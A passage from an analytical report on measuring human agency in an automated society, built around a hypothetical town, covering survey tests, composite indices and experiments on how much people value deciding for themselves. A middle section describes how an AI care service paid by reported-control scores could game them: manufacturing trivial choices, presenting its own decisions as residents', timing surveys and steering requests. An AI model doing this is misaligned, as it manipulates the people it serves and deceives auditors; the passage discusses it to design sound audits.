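| Poor care, residents decide | 4 | 6 | 5 |

On measure A, letting residents decide adds 4.5 points on average and good care adds 1.5. On measure B, letting residents decide adds 0.5 points and good care adds 3.5. Both measures would correlate with control to some degree, and a researcher who compared only the second and third rows would think both worked well. Researchers may choose that comparison because the groups are easy to find, but wealthy, healthy people who run their own lives will score differently from poor, ill people who don't on almost any measure of something good.

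The National Core Indicators survey unintentionally came close to this test. Answers differed between institutions and people's own homes on the question of who decides how people spend their free time, but not on the question of whether they have enough choice.

Researchers have to establish how much control people have without using the measure they are testing, or the argument is circular. In care homes, they can use test requests. If staff at one home agree to 90% of reasonable requests for a different bedtime and staff at another agree to 10%, residents of the two homes differ in effective control over their bedtimes, whatever anyone believes about them. Brochures can't establish this, since most homes claim to respect residents' choices.

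For political questions, the obvious group to test is citizens of rich autocracies, who tend to be well off but have little say in government. If they reported as much say as Norwegians do, the question would probably be measuring approval of the government. Fear could produce the same answers, though, so where criticism is dangerous, researchers can't tell from a failed test what is wrong with the question.

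### How the tests can mislead

Mood affects answers about both satisfaction and control. A woman whose daughter phoned that morning might rate each a point higher, and a cheerful temperament would raise both ratings all the time. The standard correction for measurement error assumes that the errors in the two answers are unrelated, so it overstates the overlap when those errors share a cause. If mood accounted for 0.10 of the observed correlation of 0.45 in the example above, the corrected figure would be about 0.59 instead of 0.76.

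Asking about control and satisfaction on different days would reduce the influence of passing mood on both answers, but not the influence of temperament. A better remedy is to measure control in more than one way. The psychologists Donald Campbell and Donald Fiske argued in 1959 that two methods of measuring the same thing should correlate more strongly than one method's measurements of two different things. Suppose that people's reported control has a correlation of 0.45 with their reported satisfaction, but only 0.20 with the share of their test requests that their care service carries out. Then the control question tracks their welfare more closely than their effective control over the service. Test requests are a noisy measure too, so researchers should correct both correlations for reliability before drawing that conclusion.

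Adaptation can also hide a loss, because scores stay steady if people lower their expectations as fast as they lose control. Comparing newcomers to Ostrey with long-term residents under the same service would help. If newcomers report much less control, and their answers rise over the following years while the service goes on refusing the same requests, people are getting used to it. (Some of the rise might come from learning what to ask for, so the test requests should include things that newcomers want.)

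People also rate their own agency against different standards. Someone who grew up directing her own household and someone who grew up under automated care could both answer 7 out of 10 and mean different things. Survey researchers address this with anchoring vignettes, short descriptions of imaginary people whom respondents rate on the same scale they use for themselves. Researchers can then see how each respondent uses the scale.

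Suppose a survey in Ostrey describes two people whose care services plan their days. Ana's service makes about half of the changes she asks for, while Ben's never makes any. Two residents answer as follows.

| | Older resident | Younger resident |
|---|---|---|
| Own control | 7 | 7 |
| Ana's control | 5 | 9 |
| Ben's control | 2 | 7 |

The older resident rates herself above Ana, while the younger one rates himself level with Ben, who has no control over his day. Researchers can compare generations more fairly by discarding the raw scores of 7 and recording only where each person stands relative to Ana and Ben.

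Gary King and colleagues showed in 2004 how much vignettes can change the results of a survey question about people's say in government. Respondents in China reported more say than respondents in Mexico, even though Mexicans had recently voted out a party that had governed for 71 years. The vignettes described people with varying amounts of influence over problems such as a lack of clean water. When King and colleagues compared respondents' ratings of themselves with their ratings of the people in the vignettes, Mexico ranked above China.

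The method assumes that people apply the same standard to themselves as to Ana and Ben, and that everyone understands the descriptions in the same way. The first assumption seems doubtful for people who are proud of their independence and might judge themselves generously. Vignettes also can't correct a mistaken belief. If the younger resident wrongly thought that his service would make any change he asked for, he would rate himself well above Ben, and nothing in his answers would reveal the mistake.

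The most serious problem arises when a company or an AI system benefits from a high score. Suppose Ostrey pays its care provider a bonus for each point of reported control. The AI running the service could earn the bonus by carrying out more of what people ask for. It could also ask them to confirm plans it had already made, offer a choice between two nearly identical lunches, or describe its own decisions as theirs. It might learn to send out the survey just after granting a request. It could do all this without intending to deceive anyone, because training that rewards high scores would favour whatever raised them. Agreeing to a resident's request for a different hospital also costs the provider more than sending her a cheerful message about her choices.

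Langer and Rodin's experiment is a mild precedent for making people happier without giving them much more control. Nursing home residents apparently became happier after receiving a talk about responsibility, a plant and a choice of film night, though they gained no say in how the home was run. An AI service could give each resident a personalised version of that talk every morning. Claude's users already give above-average approval to conversations in which they risk handing over their judgement, so a service that optimised for how people feel could well leave them with less control but higher welfare scores.

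Overlap statistics would not detect this. If the service raised reported control without affecting satisfaction, the correlation between the two could fall, making the control question look more distinct from welfare. Auditors therefore need evidence that the service can't influence through people's feelings. If reported control in Ostrey rises from 6 to 8 in the year after the bonus starts, but the service carries out 60% of test requests both before and after, then probably only the feeling of control has increased. Auditors could be surer if the town introduced the bonus in a random half of its districts, because they could compare both figures between districts with and without the bonus over the same year.

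The test requests have to look like ordinary ones, or the service could learn to grant the tests and refuse the rest. They should also include requests that are expensive for the provider to grant, such as leaving the service altogether. The town should not move the bonus from reported control to the share of test requests that the service carries out, because that would give the provider a reason to steer residents towards small requests it can easily grant, until they no longer thought of asking for the kinds of things the auditors request.

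## Combining indicators without letting welfare cover for lost agency

A government that ran all of these surveys and tests would have dozens of figures on agency. Most voters and ministers would look at only one or two, so somebody would have to combine the figures. Some common methods would hide a large loss of agency behind a gain in welfare, even if every figure were accurate.

### Counting each person's shortfalls

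A method from research on poverty suits agency well. Alkire and Foster (2008), in *Counting and Multidimensional Poverty Measurement*, proposed counting each person's deprivations, with one cutoff for each kind of deprivation and another for the total. Alkire, Foster and colleagues, in *Multidimensional Poverty Measurement and Analysis*, set out the steps and note that the method can also measure things other than poverty. For agency, the steps would be:

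1. Choose the indicators, and collect data on all of them for the same people.
2. Set a cutoff for each indicator. Anyone below it has a shortfall.
3. Give each indicator a weight, so that the weights add up to 1.
4. Add up the weights of each person's shortfalls to get her score.
5. Set a second cutoff, which is the score at which a person counts as lacking agency.
6. Calculate the share of people who lack agency ($H$) and their average score ($A$), known as the intensity.
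7. Multiply the two:

$$M_0 = H \times A$$

Suppose Ostrey has only ten residents, and researchers ask five equally weighted questions about each. Does her care provider make at least eight of every ten changes she asks for? Can she refuse a treatment and get a different one? Does she decide how to spend her income? Could she switch providers without losing money? If a decision about her is wrong, can she get it reversed? A resident counts as lacking agency if the answer to two or more of these questions is no.

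Before automation, three residents have two shortfalls each, four have one and three have none, so $H$ is 0.3, $A$ is 2/5, or 0.4, and $M_0$ is 0.12. Afterwards, six residents have three shortfalls each, two have one and two have none. $H$ and $A$ are both 0.6, so $M_0$ is 0.36, which means the people who lack agency have 18 of the town's 50 possible shortfalls, up from six.

The method ignores the shortfalls of anyone below the second cutoff. This is reasonable if a single shortfall often reflects a quirk or a mistake in the data, but the measure would not register a resident's first loss. Multiplying by intensity matters because the share alone can miss a decline. If the six residents each went from three shortfalls to five, $H$ would stay at 0.6 but $M_0$ would rise to 0.6.

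Researchers can also break the total down by group or by indicator. If none of the six residents could switch providers, that indicator would contribute 0.6 × 0.2 = 0.12, a third of the total. Because the method uses only whether a person falls below each cutoff, it works with answers such as "some" and "a lot", which have an order but no exact distance between them.

Collective control fits less well because a test of whether the council can change the budget has the same result for every resident. If researchers added the test as a sixth indicator and the council failed it, every resident would gain a shortfall, and the number of residents lacking agency would rise from six to eight. It seems better to report collective control separately.

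### The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index

The best-known application of this method to agency is the Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index, which the International Food Policy Research Institute (IFPRI) helped develop and launched in 2012. The US government commissioned it to track the effects of Feed the Future, its programme to support farming in poor countries. According to IFPRI's *Women's Empowerment Measurement Tools* (2025), 280 organisations in 69 countries have used the original version.

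*The Women's Empowerment in Agriculture Index* (Alkire, Meinzen-Dick and colleagues, 2013) gives each of five domains 20% of the weight and divides that share equally among the domain's indicators.

| Domain | A woman has no shortfall if she |
|---|---|
| Production | has a say in farming decisions, or could if she wanted; acts mainly on her own values (the Relative Autonomy Index) |
| Resources | owns major assets, alone or jointly; helps decide whether to buy or sell them; has access to credit and a say in its use |
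| Income | has a say in how to use income |
| Leadership | is active in a community group; is comfortable speaking in public |
| Time | worked less than 10.5 hours in the past day; is not dissatisfied with her leisure time |

A woman counts as disempowered if her shortfalls add up to more than 20% of the total weight. Alkire and colleagues chose this threshold after trying several, partly to leave reasonable room for improvement. The published index gives 90% of its weight to $1 - M_0$ and 10% to a measure of equality between women and men in the same household, a split that Alkire and colleagues call "somewhat arbitrary".

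The first indicator handles delegation well. If a husband leaves the finances to his wife because they bore him, but could have a say if he wanted, neither has a shortfall. The time domain is more of a problem because it partly measures welfare. For example, a woman might work too many hours, be unhappy with her leisure, have no say in farming decisions and be uncomfortable speaking in public. Her shortfalls would add up to 40%. If a machine took over her farm work and gave her enough free time, they would fall to 20% and she would count as empowered, even though she had no more say than before.

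The index also relies on what people report. When husbands and wives answered the same questions about who made decisions, their answers matched exactly in 43% of cases and flatly contradicted each other in 28%. The researchers dropped a question about political influence because the pattern across countries did not seem consistent. In Bangladesh, 63% of women but only 20% of men felt they could change things in their community.

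Results depend heavily on the choice of indicators and cutoffs. *A Multi-Country Validation and Sensitivity Analysis* (Seymour, Faas and colleagues, 2023) compared a shortened version of the index with a version revised for evaluating development projects, which has ten equally weighted indicators and generally stricter cutoffs. In data from the same six projects, 57% of women counted as empowered under the shortened version and 23% under the revised one. Neither figure is wrong, but a headline giving only one would be misleading.

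Seymour and colleagues also corrected a flaw that would matter in an automated economy. Earlier versions of the index covered decisions on the farm, so a woman who left the farm to start her own business could appear to lose power. The revised version includes decisions about businesses and paid jobs. If machines did most of the work, even those questions would apply to few people, and an index would need to cover decisions about services, public budgets and income from machines.

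This group's newest tool, the Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems, is no longer specific to farming. Myers, Heckert and colleagues, in *Applying the Women's Empowerment Metric in National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)*, describe the version its developers presented in March 2025. It takes 15 minutes and has 12 indicators in four equally weighted domains. Three domains cover people's beliefs about what women may choose, their influence over decisions and their part in community life. The fourth covers resources that make agency possible, including communication technology, financial services and property rights. Nearly everyone in Ostrey would score well on the first two, whoever was in charge.

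Yount, Quisumbing and colleagues (2026), in *Women's Empowerment Metric for National Statistical Systems (WEMNS)*, tested the metric's questions in Bangladesh, Malawi and Nepal. Most of the scores correlated only weakly with measures of basic needs and subjective well-being, which suggests that the metric does not simply duplicate those measures. But only one of the 13 sets of questions could support comparisons between women's and men's scores, and none could support comparisons between countries. Yount and colleagues conclude that the measures need refinement before anyone uses them for such comparisons.

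### How a welfare gain can hide the loss

Now suppose Ostrey's average welfare, on a scale from 0 to 1, rises from 0.70 to 0.95 after automation because people are richer and healthier. To get one index of how its residents are doing, the town defines agency as $1 - M_0$ and combines it with welfare.

| | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Share lacking agency ($H$) | 0.3 | 0.6 |
| Intensity ($A$) | 0.4 | 0.6 |
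| Agency ($1 - M_0$) | 0.88 | 0.64 |
| Welfare | 0.70 | 0.95 |
| Average of agency and welfare | 0.79 | 0.795 |
| Geometric mean of agency and welfare | 0.785 | 0.780 |
| Lower of the two | 0.70 | 0.64 |

Twice as many people lack agency, and they lack more of it, but the average rises slightly, so a government could truthfully report that the index is at a record high.

In 2008 the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich countries, and the European Commission's Joint Research Centre published a handbook on such indices that warns about this problem. In one example, a country that scores 21, 1, 1 and 1 on four measures has the same average as a country that scores 6 on all four, though conditions in the two are very different.

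The usual remedy is the geometric mean, which multiplies the scores and takes the root. It gives the unbalanced country about 2.1 and the balanced one 6. UNDP switched its Human Development Index to the geometric mean in 2010, partly so that a high score in one area would compensate less for a low score in another.

In Ostrey, however, the geometric mean falls by less than 1%, too little for anyone to notice. It responds to proportional changes, so the 27% fall in agency and the 36% rise in welfare almost cancel out. If welfare had reached 0.97, the geometric mean would have risen. The geometric mean penalises imbalance severely only when one score is close to zero, and by the time agency fell that low, most residents would have lost almost all the agency the index measures.

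Using the lower of the two scores prevents one from compensating for the other, but it understates the loss of agency. The result falls by only 0.06 while agency falls by 0.24, because welfare was the lower score before automation. Agency could have dropped from 0.88 to 0.70 without changing the result.

The counting method doesn't solve this problem if welfare goes into the same list as agency. Suppose the town adds five welfare indicators, gives all ten equal weights and keeps the second cutoff at 40%, which is now four shortfalls. Before automation, the three residents who lacked agency each had two agency shortfalls and two welfare shortfalls, and nobody else reached four. $M_0$ is therefore 0.3 × 0.4 = 0.12, as before. After automation, nobody has a welfare shortfall, so the six residents with three agency shortfalls score only 30%, which is below the cutoff, and $M_0$ falls to zero.

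An index can also include welfare measures that are labelled as agency. In *Agency for Sustainable Development*, a report commissioned by UNDP, Patil and Rovenskaya (2024) suggest measuring "economic agency" by national product and personal income, and "primary agency" by nutrition, shelter and similar needs. They acknowledge that national product is a very rough proxy and that indicators of agency often measure outcomes instead. By these measures, both kinds of agency would appear to be higher than ever in Ostrey.

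### Checking the weights and cutoffs

Kim and colleagues, who proposed the AI Power Disparity Index, list the OECD handbook's ten steps. The sixth is weighting and aggregation, the seventh is testing how much the results depend on such choices, and the eighth is returning to the data to see which indicators drive the result.

In Ostrey, the weight on agency decides whether the average rises or falls. If that weight is $w$, the average changes by

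$$-0.24w + 0.25(1-w) = 0.25 - 0.49w$$

so it falls only if agency gets more than about 51% of the weight. With 40% on agency, the index rises from 0.772 to 0.826. With 60%, it falls from 0.808 to 0.764. No amount of data can settle which weight is right, because it depends on how much people value control compared with comfort. An index whose direction depends on that judgement should not present its result as a finding about the town.

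The second cutoff needs the same check. The table applies every possible cutoff short of five to the ten residents' agency indicators.

| Shortfalls needed to count as lacking agency | $M_0$ before | $M_0$ after |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.40 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 0.36 |
| 3 | 0 | 0.36 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 |

The first three cutoffs all show a large loss, so that conclusion is fairly robust. The size of the loss is much less certain, and a cutoff of four would miss it. A government that wanted good news could choose four and describe it as a focus on the most serious cases. To prevent this, the town should fix its cutoffs before it collects the data and also publish the results for the other cutoffs.

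Statisticians can also derive the weights from the data. Seymour and colleagues tried a method that gives less weight to indicators that closely track each other and so add little information. The projects' estimated effects on women's overall empowerment changed little, but the effects on the gap between women and men were no longer statistically significant. The researchers concluded that the index was "not entirely robust" to the choice of weights. They kept equal weights, which are easier to explain and stay the same from one project to the next. That seems right for a public index, because weights based on correlations do not reflect how important each indicator is and can change whenever somebody collects new data.

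### One index, two indices or a set of floors

The main argument for a single number is that people pay attention to it. Kim and colleagues point to the Human Development Index, which helped broaden economic policy beyond growth and income. A single number also lets people compare places and years, and can show a government where it lags. Agency may need a single number more than welfare does, because welfare already has famous statistics such as national income and life expectancy. A report with 40 tables on agency would probably get less attention than those statistics.

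The OECD handbook warns that a badly built index can mislead policymakers, lead to simplistic conclusions and hide failures. Measures can also seem comparable when they are not, as the tests in Bangladesh, Malawi and Nepal showed. Patil and Rovenskaya recommend against combining the different kinds of agency into one indicator and prefer a chart that shows them separately.

These objections are much stronger against an index that combines agency with welfare than against a score for agency alone. A single agency score for Ostrey would have fallen clearly, from 0.88 to 0.64. Publishing it next to the welfare score, which rose from 0.70 to 0.95, would let people see both changes and debate whether the gain in welfare justified the loss of agency.

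UNDP has published two such indices before. In 1995 it introduced one that adjusted health, education and income for inequality between women and men, and another, the Gender Empowerment Measure, that covered women's share of political and economic power. In 2010 it replaced them with the Gender Inequality Index, which combines reproductive health, empowerment and work in a single figure. A country can now improve its score through safer childbirth or through more women in parliament, and the total does not show which.

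Even when agency and welfare have separate indices, a gain in one kind of agency can hide a loss in another. Hicks describes the economist Naila Kabeer's objection to counting decisions. Kabeer cites an Egyptian study in which husbands typically decided whether a couple would use contraception, and wives could then choose the method. A count would credit the wives with a decision, though their husbands had made the more fundamental one. In Ostrey, a resident could gain control over her income and lose the ability to switch providers, yet her agency score would stay the same.

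Two towns can also have the same total when their shortfalls are distributed differently. Six residents with three shortfalls each give an $M_0$ of 0.36, but so do three residents with all five and one with three. The second town has fewer people who lack agency, but those people have more shortfalls on average. Publishing $H$ and $A$ separately would show the difference, since they are 0.6 and 0.6 in the first town and 0.4 and 0.9 in the second.

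Hicks argues that a measure of agency should be most sensitive to people who start with little power. He criticises the Gender Empowerment Measure because two-thirds of it depended on posts that almost only elite women could get, such as seats in parliament and senior management jobs. An index for an automated society would have the same weakness if it mainly counted the humans on the boards of AI companies.

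Floors deal with compensation more directly. Each important indicator gets a minimum level, and a breach triggers a warning however well the other indicators are doing. The drawback is false alarms. If each of seven indicators has an independent 5% chance of breaching its floor by accident in a given year, the chance of at least one false alarm is about 30%. Requiring an independent second test with the same error rate to confirm each breach would cut this to about 2%. A steady decline above the floor triggers no warning, so the overall trend still matters.

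The best arrangement is probably to publish an agency index and a welfare index side by side, and to set minimum levels for a few agency indicators. The agency index would attract attention and show the trend, while the minimums would stop a high score on one kind of control from making up for a low score on another. Nobody should publish an average of the two indices, although journalists may calculate one anyway.

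### A proposed minimum set

The following set of indicators is a proposal that nobody has tested as a whole. The warning levels are judgements. A country should adjust them after a trial period and then keep them fixed.

| Proposed indicator | Source | Frequency | Warning level |
|---|---|---|---|
| People who rate control over their lives at 1 to 3 out of 10 | National survey with anchoring vignettes | Yearly | Up 5 percentage points in three years |
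| Test requests that automated services carry out | Independent auditors | Twice a year | Below 80% |
| Test users who manage to leave a major service within 30 days without losing income or care | Independent auditors | Yearly | Below 90% |
| Planted wrong decisions that reviewers or appeals correct | Independent auditors | Yearly | Below 80% |
| Budget amendments that change spending as the elected body intended | Public accounts, checked by auditors | Every budget | Below 95% |
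| Votes in which an option left off the agenda would have beaten the winner | Researchers who show members the full list afterwards | Yearly | Above 10% |
| Officials' ability to draft a workable budget without AI | Practical exercise | Every three years | Not finished by the legal deadline |

Only the first indicator depends on how people feel about their control. It belongs in the set because it covers the whole population cheaply and auditors can compare it with the test requests.

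Some tests need large samples. To measure a result of 80% to within about four percentage points, auditors need 400 test requests. They should also report large and small requests separately, so that good results on easy requests can't keep a service above its floor.

An official from UN Women suggested repeating the newest women's empowerment survey every three to five years, according to Myers and colleagues. That may be often enough for property rights or attitudes to marriage, which tend to change slowly. An AI service can change overnight for all its users, so auditors should repeat the test requests after every major update as well as at the regular intervals.

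## How much welfare people give up to keep control

In Ostrey, a combined index rose or fell depending on how much weight the town gave to agency, and no statistic could determine the right weight. One approach is to find out how much people would give up to keep control of a decision. Economists have run experiments that measure this in money.

The basic method is to offer someone a bonus for letting another person decide for her, and vary the bonus until she is indifferent. If she refuses £4 and accepts £6, deciding is worth about £5 to her. But part of that £5 may be for a better result, because she expects to choose better for herself than a stranger would. Economists call this part the instrumental value of the decision. The rest is intrinsic value, the amount she would give up just to be the one who decides.

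### Paying to decide

*The Intrinsic Value of Decision Rights* (Bartling, Fehr and Herz, 2014) separated the two values with a two-part experiment. In the first part, one participant plays a principal, roughly a boss, and another plays her agent. They have two possible projects, one better for the principal and the other better for the agent. Whoever holds the right to decide picks the project and the amount of effort. More effort makes success more likely, but the decider pays for it.

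The principal states the project and effort she would choose if she kept the decision, and sets the minimum effort she would accept from the agent. If the agent has chosen at least that much, the agent's decision counts, and otherwise the principal's does. The agent chooses without seeing the minimum, so the principal has no reason to exaggerate it. A higher minimum wouldn't make the agent work harder, and it could lose her an offer she would have liked.

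Keeping the decision and only just agreeing to delegate it each give the principal a lottery. The figures below are invented.

| | Principal decides | Agent decides, with the lowest effort she accepts |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of success | 60% | 75% |
| Her payment if the project succeeds | 180 (200 minus 20 for effort) | 180 |
| Her payment if it fails | 80 (100 minus 20 for effort) | 100 |
| Average payment | 140 | 160 |
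| Certain sum she finds equally good | 135 | 155 |

The last row comes from the second part of the experiment, in which principals valued the same lotteries with no decision attached. This principal treated the two lotteries as equal when the first came with the right to decide, but valued the agent's lottery 20 points more when it didn't. Deciding must therefore have been worth about 20 points to her, or 15% of 135. Risk aversion can't explain the gap, because the two certain sums already reflect how she feels about risk. The cost of effort and the less attractive project can't explain it either, because the payments include both.

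On average, the lottery from delegating was worth 16.7% more than the lottery from deciding, and a large majority of principals valued the right to decide for its own sake. The premium was larger when the stakes were higher and when the principal and agent had similar interests. The second result is surprising, since one would expect people to guard a decision most closely from someone who wants something else. The experiment's design may partly explain it. If the agent's project pays the principal very little, even certain success may not satisfy her, but the experiment can't record a required chance of success above 100%.

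The design also relies on people getting difficult arithmetic right. A principal who forgot that delegating saves her the cost of effort might demand the same 60% chance of success she would have chosen herself. Her lottery from delegating would then be worth 148 points on average, and her mistake would look like a preference for control worth 8 points.

In *The Control Premium*, Owens, Grossman and Fackler (2014) let participants bet that either they or a partner would answer a quiz question correctly, and separately asked how likely they thought each was. Given those beliefs, participants would have bet on themselves 56.4% of the time if they only wanted money, but they did so 64.9% of the time. The average participant was willing to give up 8% to 15% of expected earnings to bet on themselves. For example, someone who thinks she has a 60% chance of answering correctly and her partner has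 a 65% chance, but bets on herself anyway, gives up about 8%.

This premium is for a different kind of control. The participant makes the decision whichever way she bets, but she pays to have the result depend on her own answer, which is closer to executional than to decisional autonomy. An automated service could let people make every decision and still take this kind of control away.

### What the premium pays for

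People might value making a decision because they like having a choice (freedom), because they like affecting what others get (power), or because they don't want others to affect what they get (non-interference). Neri and Rommeswinkel designed an experiment in 2014 to distinguish these motives and found that non-interference mattered most. *Don't patronize me! An experiment on preferences for authorship* cites their result and suggests a related motive, wanting to be the author of an outcome. If non-interference is the main motive, people may mind an AI deciding for them less than an official doing so, although the company that trained the AI can interfere just as much.

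In 2026, Freundt, Herz and Kopp published *Choosing (not) to choose*, which uses a method that avoids most of the arithmetic. Participants first chose ten times between two lotteries, while the researchers adjusted one lottery to estimate the version each participant liked as much as the other. They then offered each participant her own matched pair. She could pick one herself or let a stranger pick, at a price that varied from offer to offer. She had nothing to gain from picking well, so anything she paid was for making the choice herself.

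The 1,422 online participants would pay an average of 5% of the lottery's expected value to choose for themselves, but the median was below 1% and hardly anyone's offer was close to the average. About 54% would pay to choose, offering 14% on average. Another 19% would pay nothing either way. The remaining 27% would pay to have the stranger choose, offering 9% on average.

The average payment halved when a coin toss replaced the stranger, which is consistent with people disliking interference by others. But participants still paid something on average, and Freundt and colleagues can't rule out that some were paying to avoid randomness rather than to make the choice themselves.

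They also asked the World Values Survey question about freedom and control, and the answers had no clear relation to what people would pay. The question measures how much control people feel they have, which may differ from how much they value it. A government therefore can't use UNDP's agency gaps to estimate how much its citizens would give up to close them.

### When the delegate is an AI

In 2015 Berkeley Dietvorst and colleagues used the term "algorithm aversion" for people's reluctance to rely on algorithms that outperform them. In 2018 they reported that people were more willing to use an algorithm if they could slightly adjust its forecasts. Later experiments suggest that much of this reluctance is about giving up decisions rather than about machines.

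Ivanova-Stenzel and Tolksdorf (2025), in *Delegating in the Age of AI*, let people hand over hiring and forecasting decisions to an AI or to another person. Participants delegated too little to both, even when they knew the delegate performed better, though they were more willing to delegate to the AI than to the person. How often people refuse to delegate does not by itself measure how much welfare they give up to keep control.

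People are much more willing to use an algorithm when they can overrule it. In an experiment reported in *Delegate Pricing Decisions to an Algorithm?* (Normann, Rulié and colleagues, 2025), participants played firms that set prices against one competitor. They could let an algorithm set their prices, and they saw how profitable it had been in an earlier experiment. When the algorithm would set every price for a whole game, 53% chose to use it, compared with 82% when they could override its prices. Use declined in both groups as participants gained experience.

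In the last of five games, the average market price, and so roughly the two firms' joint profit, was 18% lower in the group that could override the algorithm than in the group that couldn't. Customers benefited, because the algorithm made its profits by keeping prices high. Participants didn't knowingly give up this profit to keep control, since many presumably expected their changes to help.

Letting people adjust a model's predictions, even slightly, can make them more willing to use it. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion with Transparency*, Bohlen, Kruschel and colleagues (2025) asked people to predict hourly bike rentals, which ranged from 0 to 1,000. They told participants that a model's predictions were off by 80 on average. When participants had to accept the model's predictions unchanged, 51.1% chose to use it. When they could change each prediction by up to 50 bikes, 73.9% did. Showing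 people how the model worked had no significant effect. Of the 68 people who rejected the model, only one made better predictions than it did. Bohlen and colleagues hadn't told them that the model usually beat people, so some may have rejected it out of overconfidence rather than a wish for control.

Being able to make a small adjustment might give some residents of Ostrey all the control they want. Offering it would also be an easy way to get their consent. A care service that let people move appointments by half an hour would probably sign up many more residents than one with fixed appointments, while still making almost every decision itself.

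*Choose Your Agent* (Zhu, Thain and colleagues, 2026) compared three ways of sharing control with the same AI. In groups of three, 243 people traded coloured chips that were worth different amounts to each person. They played one game with an adviser that suggested moves, one with a coach that commented on their own plans, and one with a delegate that made moves for them that they could not veto. When asked which they would use in future, 44% chose the adviser, 19% the delegate, 15% the coach and 21% none.

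In an earlier experiment, groups with access to the delegate gained about 16% more from trading than groups without AI. Access to the adviser made almost no difference, apparently because people changed or ignored good suggestions. People who prefer the adviser therefore seem to give up some gains, but the evidence for this is weak. The delegate's advantage was not statistically significant after Zhu and colleagues corrected for multiple comparisons. Waiting for the AI also took about ten seconds of each one-minute turn, leaving less time to consider the adviser's suggestions. Participants didn't know that the AI was the better negotiator, so many of those who preferred the adviser may not have realised that they were giving anything up.

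### People who would rather not decide

In some settings, most people prefer to delegate. TWI, a Swiss economics institute, describes an experiment in which most people readily let an algorithm choose lotteries for them if it maximised the average payout. Fewer accepted an algorithm designed to infer their preferences from their past choices. AI assistants that learn their users' tastes are more like this second algorithm.

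People are more likely to hand over decisions they find difficult. Hüholt and Szech (2026), in *Trusting machines with morality*, asked people to choose between donating a mosquito net for one child and vitamin supplements for seven. In the larger of two studies, 27.8% delegated the choice when they could give it to an AI, compared with 18.3% when they could give it to another person. Among people who found the decision very difficult, 41.0% delegated it, compared with 16.8% of those who found it very easy. People also rated AI's moral abilities more highly when they could give it a decision with real consequences. Hüholt and Szech think some people talked themselves into trusting the AI because they wanted to avoid responsibility.

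Dykstra, Exley and colleagues (2025) found that requiring people to consider a choice between investments made them more willing to let someone else choose. People may therefore overstate how much they want to make a decision themselves until they have to think about it.

Something similar may happen in medicine. In 1992 Lesley Degner and Jeffrey Sloan reported on 436 newly diagnosed cancer patients and 482 members of the public. Among the public, 64% thought they would want to choose their own treatment if they had cancer, but 59% of the patients wanted their doctors to decide. The two groups differed in more than their health, so this doesn't prove that illness changes people's minds. Attitudes have also shifted. In a 2012 review of 115 studies, Betty Chewning and colleagues found that most patients wanted to share decisions with their doctors in 50% of the studies from before 2000 and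 in 71% of the later ones.

Many people who leave the final decision to a doctor still want some control. In a 2002 survey of US adults that Wendy Levinson and colleagues analysed, 52% preferred to leave final decisions to their doctors, but 96% wanted doctors to offer them choices and ask their opinion. A study that recorded only who made the final decision would not measure that wish for control. These people seem to want what Collopy called delegated autonomy, and they can usually take the decision back by refusing the treatment or finding another doctor.

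### The payment that makes up for a lost decision

Suppose Maren, who lives in Ostrey, manages her own savings and expects to earn £1,000 a year. The town's financial service offers to take over. She would agree only if she ended up with at least £1,090, so her premium for deciding is £90. If $s$ is what she expects to earn herself, $m$ what the service would earn her and $d$ her premium, the yearly payment that leaves her indifferent is

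$$t = d - (m - s)$$

If the service would earn her £1,040, she needs another £50 to hand over her savings. If it would earn her £1,120, the formula gives −£30, which means she would hand them over without payment and consider herself £30 better off.

Tobias finds managing money tedious. He also expects to earn £1,000, but he would hand over his savings even if they then earned only £940, so his premium is −£60. The service earns £1,040, so he would pay up to £100 a year to use it. The average payment he and Maren need is −£25. A council that looked only at the average might move everyone to the service, which would leave Maren £50 worse off by her own reckoning. Letting each person choose would avoid this.

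The amount people pay for an AI service is a poor substitute for these figures. *What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (2026) found that the amount willing buyers would pay depended mainly on the savings and extra expenses they expected. Tobias's £100 also includes £40 of extra earnings, so it overstates how much he dislikes deciding.

How much people will give up for control also depends on whether they already have it, because people often ask more to give something up than they would pay to get it. Maren would accept £90 less a year to keep running her own savings, but if the service already ran them, she might accept only £30 less to take over. The service actually earns £40 a year more than she would, so she would stay with whichever arrangement she started with, and whoever set the default would in effect decide for her.

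### From single choices to an automated society

The average payment in Freundt and colleagues' study was worth less than seven pence, so multiplying 5% by a household's income to estimate the value of control in a life under automated care would be a guess, and it could be too high or too low. Bartling and colleagues' premium rose with the stakes, yet many cancer patients let someone else make one of the most important decisions they will ever face. In *Beyond Algorithm Aversion*, Schaap, Bosse and Hendriks Vettehen (2025) asked people to trade control against better results from algorithms, and the weight people gave each depended on the context.

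A more serious problem is that the cleanest experiments deliberately remove the instrumental value of control to test whether people value choosing for its own sake. But being able to correct a system that has gone wrong is an instrumental benefit, and probably most of what people could lose through gradual disempowerment. Someone who places no value on choosing for its own sake could therefore still be very unwise to give up her vote.

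Adding up the prices people would accept for single decisions doesn't give the price they would accept for all of them. Maren might hand over any one of ten decisions for £50 because she would keep the other nine. She might want much more than £500 for all ten, since the last few decisions would let her challenge the rest. A company that bought them one at a time could pay far less than she would ask for the whole set.

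The losses in these experiments are also brief. Participants in Normann and colleagues' study could take back control of their pricing at the start of each new game. Suppose a service earns Maren an extra £40 a year, but each year there is a 5% chance that it starts losing her £500 a year. If she can leave after a year, the risk costs her £25 on average, which is less than she gains. If she can never leave and has 20 years ahead of her, losses that began in the first year would total £10,000, and a 5% chance of that costs her £500 on average.

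Her premium could also change after she gives up control. After ten years without managing her savings, she might have lost both the skill and the interest, and put a value of £0 on the decision she once valued at £90. A survey at that point would suggest that she had lost nothing in the handover. Experiments that last a few hours at most can't detect this change or settle which of her two valuations should count.

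Finally, an individual's price leaves out how her choice affects other people. Even in Zhu and colleagues' small trading game, the trades that people proposed by hand created 16% more value when the group had access to the AI delegate than when it had access to the adviser. Those side effects were good, but others might be harmful. Suppose Ostrey has 10,000 voters, and each would let an AI company cast her vote for £50 because one vote almost never changes a result. The company could buy a majority for about £250,000, even if residents would together pay many millions to keep control of the council. To price that loss, researchers would have to ask people how much money they would accept if the whole town gave up control at once. Answers to hypothetical questions about such large changes are much less reliable than choices with real money.

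## Whether gains in welfare can make up for lost agency

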